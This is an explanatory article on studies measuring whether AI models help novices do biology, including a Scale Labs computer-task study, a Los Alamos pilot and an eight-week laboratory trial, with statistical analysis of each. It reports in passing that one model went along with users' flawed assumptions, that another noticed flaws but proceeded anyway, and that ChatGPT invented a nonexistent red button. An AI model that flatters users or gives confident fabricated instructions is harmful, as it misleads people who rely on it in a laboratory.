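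The exercises do give some evidence of how models respond to mistakes. Experts who tested Mythos Preview found that it tended to elaborate on a user's flawed assumption instead of challenging it. Several thought it helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one warned that people may simply be worse at noticing errors outside their own field. Mythos 5 often identified scientific flaws in a request but proceeded anyway, and it recovered poorly when experts pointed out its errors. But it improved on most measures of a computer-based design task when Anthropic gave it eight earlier attempts with their scores. The model could evidently learn from clear feedback, but people troubleshooting a failed experiment seldom have such scores.

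Trials that score written plans can identify those that would fail on the first attempt. If a protocol contains a mistake that guarantees failure, anyone who follows it exactly will fail, and there is no need to spend eight weeks in a laboratory to find out. The outcome of later attempts depends on how often people can find and fix such mistakes.

Suppose one plan has four fatal errors and another has seven, roughly the averages for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Suppose also that people have the same probability of finding and fixing each error, independently of the others.

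| Chance of fixing each error | Success with four errors | Success with seven errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 41% | 21% |

The better plan multiplies the chance of success by eight for people who fix half of their errors, but only doubles it for people who fix 80%. Going from fixing half to fixing 80% helps more than having the better plan does, and a written-plan trial doesn't measure what share of their errors people fix. Anthropic says that a significant gap would remain between even a perfect-scoring protocol and its execution.

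Scoring that stops at the first error can also hide how close someone is to a working plan. Pencharz and colleagues give the example of two plans that both score 2 out of 10 because they lack the same component. Adding it would raise one score to 3 and the other to 8. The person whose plan would reach 8 needs one good piece of troubleshooting advice, while the other person still has many problems to find. The Institute therefore also awards partial credit for everything a plan gets right.

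Pencharz and colleagues also propose a score based on "nudges". A second AI model, with access to the rubric, would give just enough of a hint for the first to reach the next level, and the score would be the number of hints needed to complete the plan. Counting hints would come closer to measuring recovery than any of the scores above, but the second model would start with information about what was wrong, which someone with a failed experiment has to work out.

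## Novices working with AI for hours on computer-based biology tasks

The biologists in Anthropic's trials already knew their field. In a study published in February 2026, Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, worked with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley to test how far people without that training could get with AI. Participants spent up to 13 hours on a task and could question several models as often as they liked, but they did all the work on a computer. Many of the questions came from tests that developers give to models, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so the researchers could also compare novices using AI to the models alone.

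### The participants and their tasks

Fifty-seven people took part. Ten, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions. The other 47, who had studied science or technology and could program in Python, worked on coding tasks and a long virology exercise. Scale Labs notes that some people in both groups had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have been better than most novices at getting help from a model.

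| Task set | What it covers | Tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common techniques, troubleshooting and calculation | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Papers, figures, databases and faulty protocols | 28 | 1.5 hours |
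| World Class Biology | Research problems with up to five parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Programming, including simulated laboratory equipment | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

The comparison group had only the internet, while the AI group also had a choice of several leading models from mid-2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received about a third of all messages. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the study, and the researchers added it, but only 11% of participants used it. Letting people choose imitates ordinary use, but the results then depend on which models people chose and can't be attributed to any one model.

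Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. They stopped when time ran out or when they decided they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

In the main result, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). As in the AI Security Institute's protocol study, this is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. The study's adjusted estimates put accuracy at about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, roughly 3.5 times as high. If accuracy without AI is 5%, the ends of the confidence interval correspond to 12% and 27% with AI. The uplift is large even at the lower end, but on these estimates a novice with AI still gets most questions wrong.

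An odds ratio of this kind usually comes from a logistic mixed model, which the researchers describe using for other yes-or-no measures in the study. In simplified form:

- log odds of a correct answer = a + b × AI + person + question

Here AI is 1 for someone who has the models and 0 for someone who doesn't. The last two terms account for differences in people's ability and in the difficulty of the questions. The odds ratio is e^b, so a ratio of 4.16 means b is about 1.43.

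Such a model can use many answers from few people. The ten participants without a science background made a total of at least 390 attempts at 206 questions. But 40 answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of 40 people, because someone who is good at finding information will be good at it across questions. If each person stays in one group and the correlation between any two answers from the same person is 0.1, then 400 answers from ten people give about as much information as 82 independent answers (400 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.1)). The person term widens the interval to allow for this, but ten people is a small sample for estimating how much people differ.

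The adjusted rates also look low compared with the raw scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI averaged 27.7% and novices without it 5.1%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the averages were 41.3% and 10.4%. The adjusted rates are probably lower because the model averages log odds instead of percentages. If people get one question right 1% of the time and another 50% of the time, their average score is about 26%, but averaging the log odds gives only 9%. The 17% figure is therefore not the score to expect on any particular test.

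The all-or-nothing scoring of the select-all questions doesn't seem to explain the AI group's advantage. The researchers also counted how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to match the answer key, and the AI group was closer to it at every checkpoint.

Results on the coding tasks varied more. Scores on one rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with AI, while neither group scored anything on another.

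Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets on which the AI group did not do better. Its members averaged 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the key scientific paper and two hours to study it, and the researchers suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If so, a well-chosen paper helped about as much as a model, and the measured uplift depended on what the comparison group had. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. They had also left part of the instructions out of the last stage, so they had to score it on seven criteria instead of ten. Scale Labs writes that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. That fits the coding task with the 61-point gain, but not Long-Form Virology, which was the longest task.

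### Better than experts, worse than the model

Four of the task sets had scores from experts who used the internet but not AI. Novices with AI beat these experts on three, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% against 31.0%) and the Virology Capabilities Test (27.7% against 22.2%). Experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (32.5% against 25.3%). The novices' 5.5-point lead in virology could easily be chance, since it comes from 60 questions. These results don't show that AI makes training unnecessary, because experts with the same models might have beaten both groups.

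The novices often did worse than a model working alone, as the following scores show.

| Question set | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 63.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model), 21.1% (best model) |

The novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that people add something to the AI's performance. If one person with AI attempted each of the 18 questions, 27.8% is five correct answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 51%. A few participants also found some of these questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for that set early.

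On the first two sets in the table, the novices lost more than 20 points compared with a model alone. A person can subtract from a model's answer as well as add to it. Let m be the share of questions that the model gets right alone, k the share of those right answers that the person ends up submitting, and c the share of the model's wrong answers that the person corrects. Then:

- accuracy together = m × k + (1 − m) × c

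On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model alone (m) scored 49.2%, and novices working with AI scored 25.3%. If the novices never corrected a model's mistake, they submitted only about half of the right answers that the best model could have given them. If they corrected some, the share was smaller. Some novices may have used weaker models, since nobody could know in advance which would score best. Others may have asked in a way that didn't bring out the right answer, or received it and chosen another.

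The formula also suggests that the problem could get worse as models improve. Suppose someone rejects 10% of a model's right answers. If the model is right half the time, the person breaks even by correcting 10% of its mistakes. If it is right 90% of the time, they must correct 90% of its mistakes to break even, which a novice is unlikely to manage.

A model's own score tends to overestimate how well a novice will do with its help. Researchers have found a similar gap when members of the public consult models about medical problems. The gap might narrow even without a new model if people learned to ask better questions or to judge when to trust the answers. One reason Hong and colleagues give for running trials with people is that benchmarks don't measure whether novices can elicit the expert-level help a model can give.

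Without the novice, the model might score higher on a test, but in a laboratory nobody would be there to tell it what went wrong.

### How people used the models

After each task, participants wrote about how they had worked, and an AI model sorted their comments into categories. The reported percentages fit 77 sets of comments from people with AI and 68 from people without it. That is more than the number of participants, so some people probably count more than once.

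People with AI used the models to look things up in 94% of cases and asked directly for an answer in 81%. They said they had checked a model's output in 83% of cases, and in 52% they were unsure which model to believe. One participant described Claude and Gemini contradicting each other on a virology question. Comparing models can expose a mistake, but a novice may not be able to tell which model made it.

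Other comments suggest how participants missed some of the available help. A participant in the long virology exercise got only general suggestions until they rewrote the request to ask for exact details. Someone working on LAB-Bench thought the models had no internet access, although the available tools included Gemini's Deep Research feature, which searches the web. Participants used that feature in only 37.5% of tasks.

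The researchers found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and they suggest that too little reliance may partly explain why participants scored lower than models working alone. This is plausible, but people may also have deferred more on easier questions, where the models agreed and were more often right.

Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help from AI (35%), followed by finding information (25%). Only 12% chose spotting errors. Yet the researchers estimate that AI raised the share of responses describing the correction of a major error by 37 percentage points, while it made no significant difference to how often people explained their own reasoning. They infer that correcting errors may account for more of the improvement than participants realised. That would be encouraging for troubleshooting, but the estimate is imprecise,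 with an interval of 6 to 67 points, and only 17% of the sets of comments from people with AI mentioned such a correction.

Refusals do not appear to have held people back much. The researchers report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication in the same comments of difficulty with the models' safeguards, though this figure includes anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it.

Extra time helped the AI group more than the comparison group. Between checkpoints, scores with AI rose on most task sets, including World Class Biology and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, while scores without AI hardly changed. The main exception was again Long-Form Virology, where scores with AI fell slightly. A test that allowed only one question and one answer would not have measured these later gains.

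### Confident answers and no retest

None of the participants handled samples or equipment. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, contrasts this study with the eight-week laboratory trial and concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It adds that the physical barriers would matter less if a novice planned an experiment with AI and left the work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. Incorrect advice from the models may also have contributed to the weaker laboratory result. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that the trial's participants often received such advice.

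As with the written plans, participants could revise their answers every half-hour but on most tasks had nothing to test them against. Coding was a partial exception because a crash reveals an error, but a program can run without crashing and still get the biology wrong.

Their confidence ratings show how hard it was to recognise a wrong answer. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Equally confident people without AI were right about 35% of the time, but a much larger share of the AI group's ratings fell between 90 and 100. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer to a written question has no reason to keep working. The owner of the faulty thermometer could be just as sure that a loose wire was the only problem, but after pushing it back in, they would see that the display still read zero.

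## The Los Alamos pilot with a second attempt

In December 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues, who argue that novices lack skill more than knowledge, published a pilot study of ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. The participants worked with real samples, so they knew they had failed if their bacteria hadn't grown overnight, and they could then try again. Participants in Scale Labs' study could also revise an answer, but they seldom learned whether it was wrong.

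None of the ten participants had worked in a wet lab before. Over three days, they had to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT, running OpenAI's 2024 model o1 with the Deep Research feature. An expert gave brief guidance to participants who were stuck.

The original plan was broader than the published pilot, which tested only novices working from text. OpenAI (2024) announced that both experts and novices would "perform and troubleshoot" a safe procedure, and that users could show the model their equipment through a camera instead of describing it.

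### Ten people, one by one

| Participant | Help available | First attempt | Second attempt | Protein confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internet | Failed on day 2 | Finished | Yes |
| 2 | Internet | Failed on day 2 | Failed on day 2 | – |
| 3 | Internet | Failed on day 2 | Failed on day 2 | – |
| 4 | Internet | Finished | – | Yes |
| 5 | Internet | Failed on day 1 | Finished | No |
| 6 | ChatGPT and internet | Failed on day 2 | Finished | Yes |
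| 7 | ChatGPT and internet | Finished | – | Yes |
| 8 | ChatGPT and internet | Failed on day 2 | Failed on day 2 | – |
| 9 | ChatGPT and internet | Finished | – | No |
| 10 | ChatGPT and internet | Finished | – | Yes |

On the first attempt, one of five people finished without AI and three of five finished with it. Half of those who failed in each group recovered, meaning they succeeded on a later attempt (two of four without AI, one of two with it). The observed gap therefore comes entirely from the first attempt.

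Write p for the share of a group that finishes the first time and r for the share of the others who recover. Then:

- success within two attempts = p + (1 − p) × r

This gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% for the internet group and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% for the ChatGPT group. The gap falls from 40 percentage points to 20 even though neither group was better at recovering. When r is the same in both groups, a second attempt multiplies the gap by 1 − r, so reporting only the final result can make a first-attempt advantage look small.

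The last column shows the final laboratory measurement, which did not detect the protein for participants 5 and 9. This reduces both totals, leaving two confirmed successes without AI and three with it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues' text also disagrees with their table on how many people in the internet group recovered. The text gives one, while the table gives two, participants 1 and 5. The table is probably right, because their total of three internet finishers also requires two recoveries. That makes the recovery rate 50% both with and without AI. If only one person had recovered in the internet group, the rate without AI would be 25%, and ChatGPT would seem to help people recover.

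The first-attempt gap is hardly more reliable. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have finished on the first attempt in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the same group 52% of the time. With five people per group, only a gap of four or more people would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, a pilot of this size would produce such a gap about one time in seven.

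Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with uplift and say that measuring it would take more participants. Los Alamos National Laboratory's public summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), states that the findings show ways AI can uplift novices' skills, which is a firmer claim than the counts support.

### What the second attempt measured

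The recovery rates would be hard to interpret even with many more participants. Random assignment made the two groups of five comparable on average, but it did not make the four people who failed without AI comparable to the two who failed with it. If ChatGPT had helped the moderately able participants succeed on their first attempt, those who still failed would be the ones who found the work hardest. Recovery by half of them would then be a better result than recovery by half of those who failed in the internet group.

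The second attempts also differed in length. Participants could repeat all three days, but the table gives no second day 1 result for participants 1 and 2, who had only the internet, so they apparently resumed at day 2. Both ChatGPT users who failed started again from day 1.

Expert help also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because someone who has heard from an expert what went wrong no longer depends on the internet or ChatGPT alone. Suppose that, without expert help, 20% of people with the internet and 60% of people with AI would recover, and that an expert's hint enables three-quarters of the rest to recover. The recovery rates become 80% and 90%, and AI's advantage shrinks from 40 points to 10. The internet group had twice as many failures, so it may also have received more of the help.

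*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists overlapping treatments of this kind as a threat to validity. It also lists practice, which improves people's performance whatever tools they have. In the pilot, a successful second attempt could be due to ChatGPT, a web page, the expert, or having done the work once already. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating their comparison group's success as ground truth, because they had chosen to help people who were stuck. They recommend that future studies set a clear standard for when observers should step in.

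### Advice that failed at the bench

While preparing the pilot, the researchers first had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and speak, expecting untrained people to find this easier than text. It often told them to press a red button on laboratory equipment that had no red button. This substantially confused the volunteers, and the researchers named it the "red-button problem".

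Some volunteers also disliked the voice, were distracted when the AI interrupted with questions, or had trouble pointing the camera at their work. They generally went back to written instructions.

Switching to o1 with Deep Research seemed to solve the red-button problem, perhaps because the model could look up information about the equipment. But its answers were often too detailed, and participants lost time at the bench searching them for the next step. Written plans, by contrast, tend to score higher when they are more detailed.

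*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats these failures as more important than the success rates. It argues that a confident mistake in a laboratory can waste hours and lead people to improvise unsafely. A written test would probably count the imaginary button as one wrong statement, but in a laboratory the harm depends on how soon the novice stops looking for it and begins to doubt the advice.

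### What makes a good task

Romero-Severson and colleagues propose five criteria for choosing a laboratory task, ranked by importance. Their own task met some of these criteria better than others.

| Criterion | What it requires | The pilot's task |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmless materials, and no likely mistake that creates a hazard | Harmless bacteria and product |
| Resolving | Almost nobody in the comparison group can finish | Three of five finished without AI, given two attempts and some expert help |
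| Representative | The work and equipment match the situation that worries the researchers | The team had isolated individuals in mind, but participants had an equipped laboratory and an expert |
| Segmented | People can try each part even if they failed the one before | People who failed one day did not go on to the next |
| Objective | Results depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement | Overnight growth and a measurement of the protein |

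The pilot lost a good deal of information because its task was not segmented. On the first attempt, six people failed on day 1 or day 2, and the four who reached day 3 all passed it. Nobody can tell from this whether day 3 was easy or whether the earlier days had removed everyone who would have struggled. A segmented task would have answered that by giving people who failed a ready-made sample to continue with.

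If a task is so difficult that nobody in either group finishes it, the final result can't show whether AI helped people get further. Dividing the task into segments reduces this problem because researchers can compare participants' progress. Several of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended measuring sub-tasks for a similar reason.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think that finding a task that is both resolving and representative would take an immense investment, because researchers would have to test one candidate after another on volunteers. They suggest choosing a representative task and making it harder by limiting the time, leaving out some materials or mislabelling samples, so that volunteers face a barrier that would be hard to diagnose without AI.

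A planted obstacle of this kind would make the task a better test of troubleshooting. In the pilot, people failed through their own mistakes, so a participant could recover by repeating the work more carefully without learning what had gone wrong. If the researchers switch two labels, they know the cause of the failure and can see whether a participant finds it, and everyone faces the same fault. Dounas-Frazer and colleagues used this method with their faulty amplifier.

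The choice of obstacle could also decide the result. A fault that a model can infer from a written description would favour the AI group, while one that requires noticing a slightly odd colour might favour neither. Researchers who choose obstacles because people without AI can't diagnose them risk building the uplift into the test. Success with switched labels would also be weak evidence that novices can fix their own mistakes. The pilot did not try any planted obstacles, so how well they would work is unknown.

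### Description or statistical power

Romero-Severson and colleagues draw a more controversial lesson from the pilot, that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They prefer a detailed record of each segment, including the number and type of mistakes, and they give observations of how people use the AI the same status as the counts. They also argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies.

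The red-button problem shows the value of describing what happened in a trial. One case is enough to conclude that the AI caused a volunteer to look for a button it had invented. The description also points to the equipment, which a success rate alone would not have done, and suggests a remedy that Romero-Severson and colleagues mention. A model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

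But describing what participants did can't establish whether access to AI helped them overall. Participant 7 followed ChatGPT's advice and succeeded, but might have succeeded with only the internet, as participant 4 did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes the general point that a study without a sound causal comparison can describe what happened but not what AI access caused. The pilot assigned people to groups at random, which is the right basis for such a comparison, but it had too few people to support one.

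Differences between people are a reason to use random assignment and larger groups, rather than to give up on testing. Larger groups make it less likely that most of the capable people end up in the same one. The groups need not be impossibly large. About 25 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 60%, although detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take nearly 300 per group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with 153 participants that did test for significance.

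Romero-Severson and colleagues also want large studies, but for a different reason. They suggest a treatment group about as large as 1 divided by the probability that a malicious actor would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. Such rare successes matter because a persistent person can try many times. Someone with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt and a 1% chance of quitting after each failure will succeed about half the time. Still, a group of 100 would give researchers only a 63% chance of seeing at least one success. By the same rule, the pilot's five ChatGPT users would suit an actor with a 20% chance of giving up after each failure.

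The claim that nobody needs a yes-or-no answer is harder to defend, because developers already use thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. Luca Righetti helped run the larger trial. He writes for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the trial's result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. A detailed description of ten people would probably not have had that effect. He also acknowledges that four people had to concentrate on the trial for more than a year.

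The two sides agree on how to use such expensive studies. Righetti proposes in-depth trials perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. Romero-Severson and colleagues would run one or more large laboratory studies, find the points where AI helps or misleads people, and recreate those points in text, images and sound to test later models. One candidate is the use of laboratory equipment, a likely point of failure given their volunteers' search for the red button.

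## The eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices

The Los Alamos pilot was too small to measure uplift, and an expert helped participants who got stuck. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit Active Site, avoided both problems in a trial that ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 novices to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Nobody gave either group scientific help, and participants could attempt each task as many times as they could in eight weeks.

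### Five tasks without instructions

Together, the tasks model a viral reverse genetics workflow, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants used low-risk materials and did not have to carry the product of one task into the next. They began with a warm-up in basic technique. Three core tasks followed, starting with cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body. A fifth task tested a skill needed after the core work.

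Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, so many already knew some biology. They attended 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all.

For each task, the researchers told participants what the finished sample had to achieve but not how to produce it. Participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They also had to notice and describe any failures themselves.

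The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block some biology requests. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups.

For the internet group, the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read online forums but could not post to them or use email or messaging. These rules made the comparison easier to interpret, but they also stopped participants from asking other people for help, which people often do when an experiment fails. Only the AI group could describe its own problem and get a reply. An internet group that could post questions might have done better, so if the rules favoured either group, it was probably the AI group.

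The scientists who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers who took no part in the scoring mixed the groups' samples together. The researchers publicly registered the trial and its main outcome before it began, and they registered the detailed analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. They also made two late changes before that point, lowering the pass mark for one core task to a level their own staff could reach with the materials supplied and switching to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. Because they did not yet know the groups, they could not have chosen either change to favour one.

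### What nine completions can show

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to about 2.6 times what it was with only the internet.

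The interval is so wide because the precision of a ratio depends mainly on how many people succeed, and only nine did. When success is rare, an approximate formula for the standard error is:

- standard error of log(risk ratio) ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the numbers of successes in the two groups. With four and five successes, the standard error is 0.67, and the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 3.7 in each direction (e^(1.96 × 0.67)). Hong and colleagues used a more exact method, which gives a factor of 3.3. With 40 and 50 successes, the factor would be about 1.5.

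If AI made no difference, at least four of the nine people who succeeded would be in the AI group about 76% of the time. A statistically significant benefit would have required at least eight of the nine to be in the AI group. Two more completions in that group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2.

The trial is more informative about the absolute difference in success rates, whose interval runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. It can't rule out that AI doubled a small success rate, but it suggests that mid-2025 models were unlikely to enable a large share of such novices to finish in eight weeks.

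The researchers had planned for many more completions. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Their assumptions were least accurate for the second core task, where they assumed success rates of 58.5% without AI and 85.5% with it, but the actual rates were 18% and 16%.

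At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%. An 80% chance of detecting the doubling would have required more than 300 people per group. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish. The core sequence was such a task, but with groups of this size, using one meant that the trial could easily miss a moderate uplift, although it would have detected a very large one.

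### Results for separate tasks and steps

The plan also included a comparison for each task after the warm-up. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates as whole percentages.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (first core task) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
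| Second core task | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Fifth task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The table helps explain the main result. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt the third core task, so anyone who finished the third needed only the second to complete the set. Of the 14 people with AI who finished the third task, four had also finished the second, compared with five of the nine in the internet group. The AI group therefore lost its lead on the other two core tasks because of the second.

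The same few people also tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at each core task had been independent, about 2% of participants with AI and 1% without it would be expected to complete all three. The real figures were several times higher. Differences between people seem to have mattered a great deal, which makes a main result based on nine people even harder to interpret.

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell culture task, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). That P value comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test, which also checks for harm, would give about 0.1. The researchers tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had helped with none of them and the tests were independent, at least one P value this low would still occur about one time in five. Among the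 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was statistically significant (79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, P = 0.025). But having AI could affect who keeps attending, so the groups in that comparison may differ in other ways despite random assignment.

In an analysis that the researchers had planned as exploratory, people with AI also spent about six fewer days on average without success in cell culture, over a period of about 53 days. Someone who stayed to the end without succeeding counts for the whole period, so the figure combines faster success with more frequent success. It doesn't mean that the typical successful person was six days faster. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues treat time as a measure of general efficiency.

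The researchers had also registered an intermediate milestone for each task. More people with AI than without it reached the milestone in three of the four later tasks, and 13% of each group reached it in the third core task. Again, none of the differences was statistically significant.

An exploratory analysis divided these four tasks into 22 steps, from starting the task to passing it. The completion rate was higher in the AI group for every step except the last one of the second core task. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a group that starts ahead will usually stay ahead for several steps. The result is therefore weaker evidence than getting at least 21 heads in 22 tosses of a fair coin, which would happen only about once in 180,000 tries. It makes more sense to count four results, one per task. The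 probability that AI helped people get further, estimated with a statistical model for each task, ranged from 81% to 96%.

Some of the steps, such as reporting a start or requesting materials, whether or not they are the right ones, also show activity more than skill. In the second core task, the AI group made its first requests sooner but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. AI may have been most useful for getting people started, which matters to a novice in an unfamiliar laboratory, but the final success rates show how much could still go wrong afterwards.

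### An estimate pooled across tasks

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single analysis that they had not planned. It estimates that AI makes success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. (The upper limit matches that of the main result only by coincidence.)

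The model resembles the one behind the odds ratio in Scale Labs' study, but it gives each task its own AI effect. In simplified form, with AI equal to 1 or 0 as before:

- log odds of success = task + person + (average AI effect + task's own AI effect) × AI

The model assumes that the effects on different tasks are similar, so it pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly for tasks with few successes. This raises the risk ratio for the core sequence from a raw value of 0.79 to an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

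The higher figure is more trustworthy if AI helps by similar amounts across the tasks. Borrowing from other tasks is reasonable if the AI group did badly on the second core task by chance, but misleading if the models were particularly bad at that task. There is some reason to think they were, since Hong and colleagues report that the models often gave incorrect answers on it, and Rodriguez and colleagues later found the same in the chat transcripts. The pooled estimate is probably a better guide to laboratory tasks in general than to this particular sequence.

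Even the top of the pooled interval is below the uplift on computer-based tasks. In Scale Labs' study, novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly. The same odds ratio would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 23%, a risk ratio of 3.4. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks, but chance alone would not easily explain the gap.

### Attempts, prompts and images

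The number of attempts was the trial's closest measure of troubleshooting. For the warm-up, the median number of attempts needed to succeed was eight in the internet group and five in the AI group. For cell culture it was four and three, and for the other tasks it was two in both groups. Half of the internet group's successes in the warm-up took at least eight attempts, so a trial that allowed only one would have recorded most of the people who eventually succeeded as failures.

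The smaller number of attempts with AI could mean that people made fewer mistakes at the start or corrected mistakes sooner. Only the second would be better troubleshooting. The medians also leave out everyone who never succeeded, including people who may have failed many times before giving up. As with recovery in the Los Alamos pilot, random assignment doesn't make the remaining people comparable.

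None of the 22 steps scored in the trial recorded whether a participant had worked out why a sample failed. Someone who found the cause and corrected it would get the same result as someone who repeated the work more carefully. The researchers did keep chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks, which made it possible to look into the causes of failure later.

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes. Individual totals ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Forty per cent of the group had no recorded image uploads, but the share who never uploaded one may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude, which produced about a quarter of the text.

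Heavier use had no significant link with success. In an analysis that was not in the original plan, people whose use was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (interval 0.71 to 2.73). For images, the ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues write that people who used the models more did not perform better, and they take this as evidence against a simple positive relationship between AI use and success. The cell culture interval is too wide to support that conclusion, since it includes both a considerable benefit and some harm. It is also compatible with the UK AI Security Institute's report that novices who interacted more with a model succeeded more often.

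Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because participants who were struggling could have used the models more, which would hide a real benefit. Someone whose cells keep dying has more to ask about than someone whose cells are healthy. Righetti writes for METR that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and that more data is needed to know whether images help.

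A test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success in cell culture better than the amount of AI use did. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success, similar to the 1.79 times for participants with AI compared with those without it (calculated from the raw counts). Participants took the reasoning test at the end of the trial, so that result excludes people who had dropped out.

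Both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group still used YouTube often, though it ran fewer internet searches than the internet group. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey tacit knowledge better than text can.

Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group, who worked without it, became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' limitations rather than to the difficulty of the work. Another possible reason is that the AI group was judging real answers while the internet group was imagining them. Opinions are also an unreliable measure of uplift, because the AI group got further on nearly every step despite losing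 confidence in the models.

### What forecasters had expected

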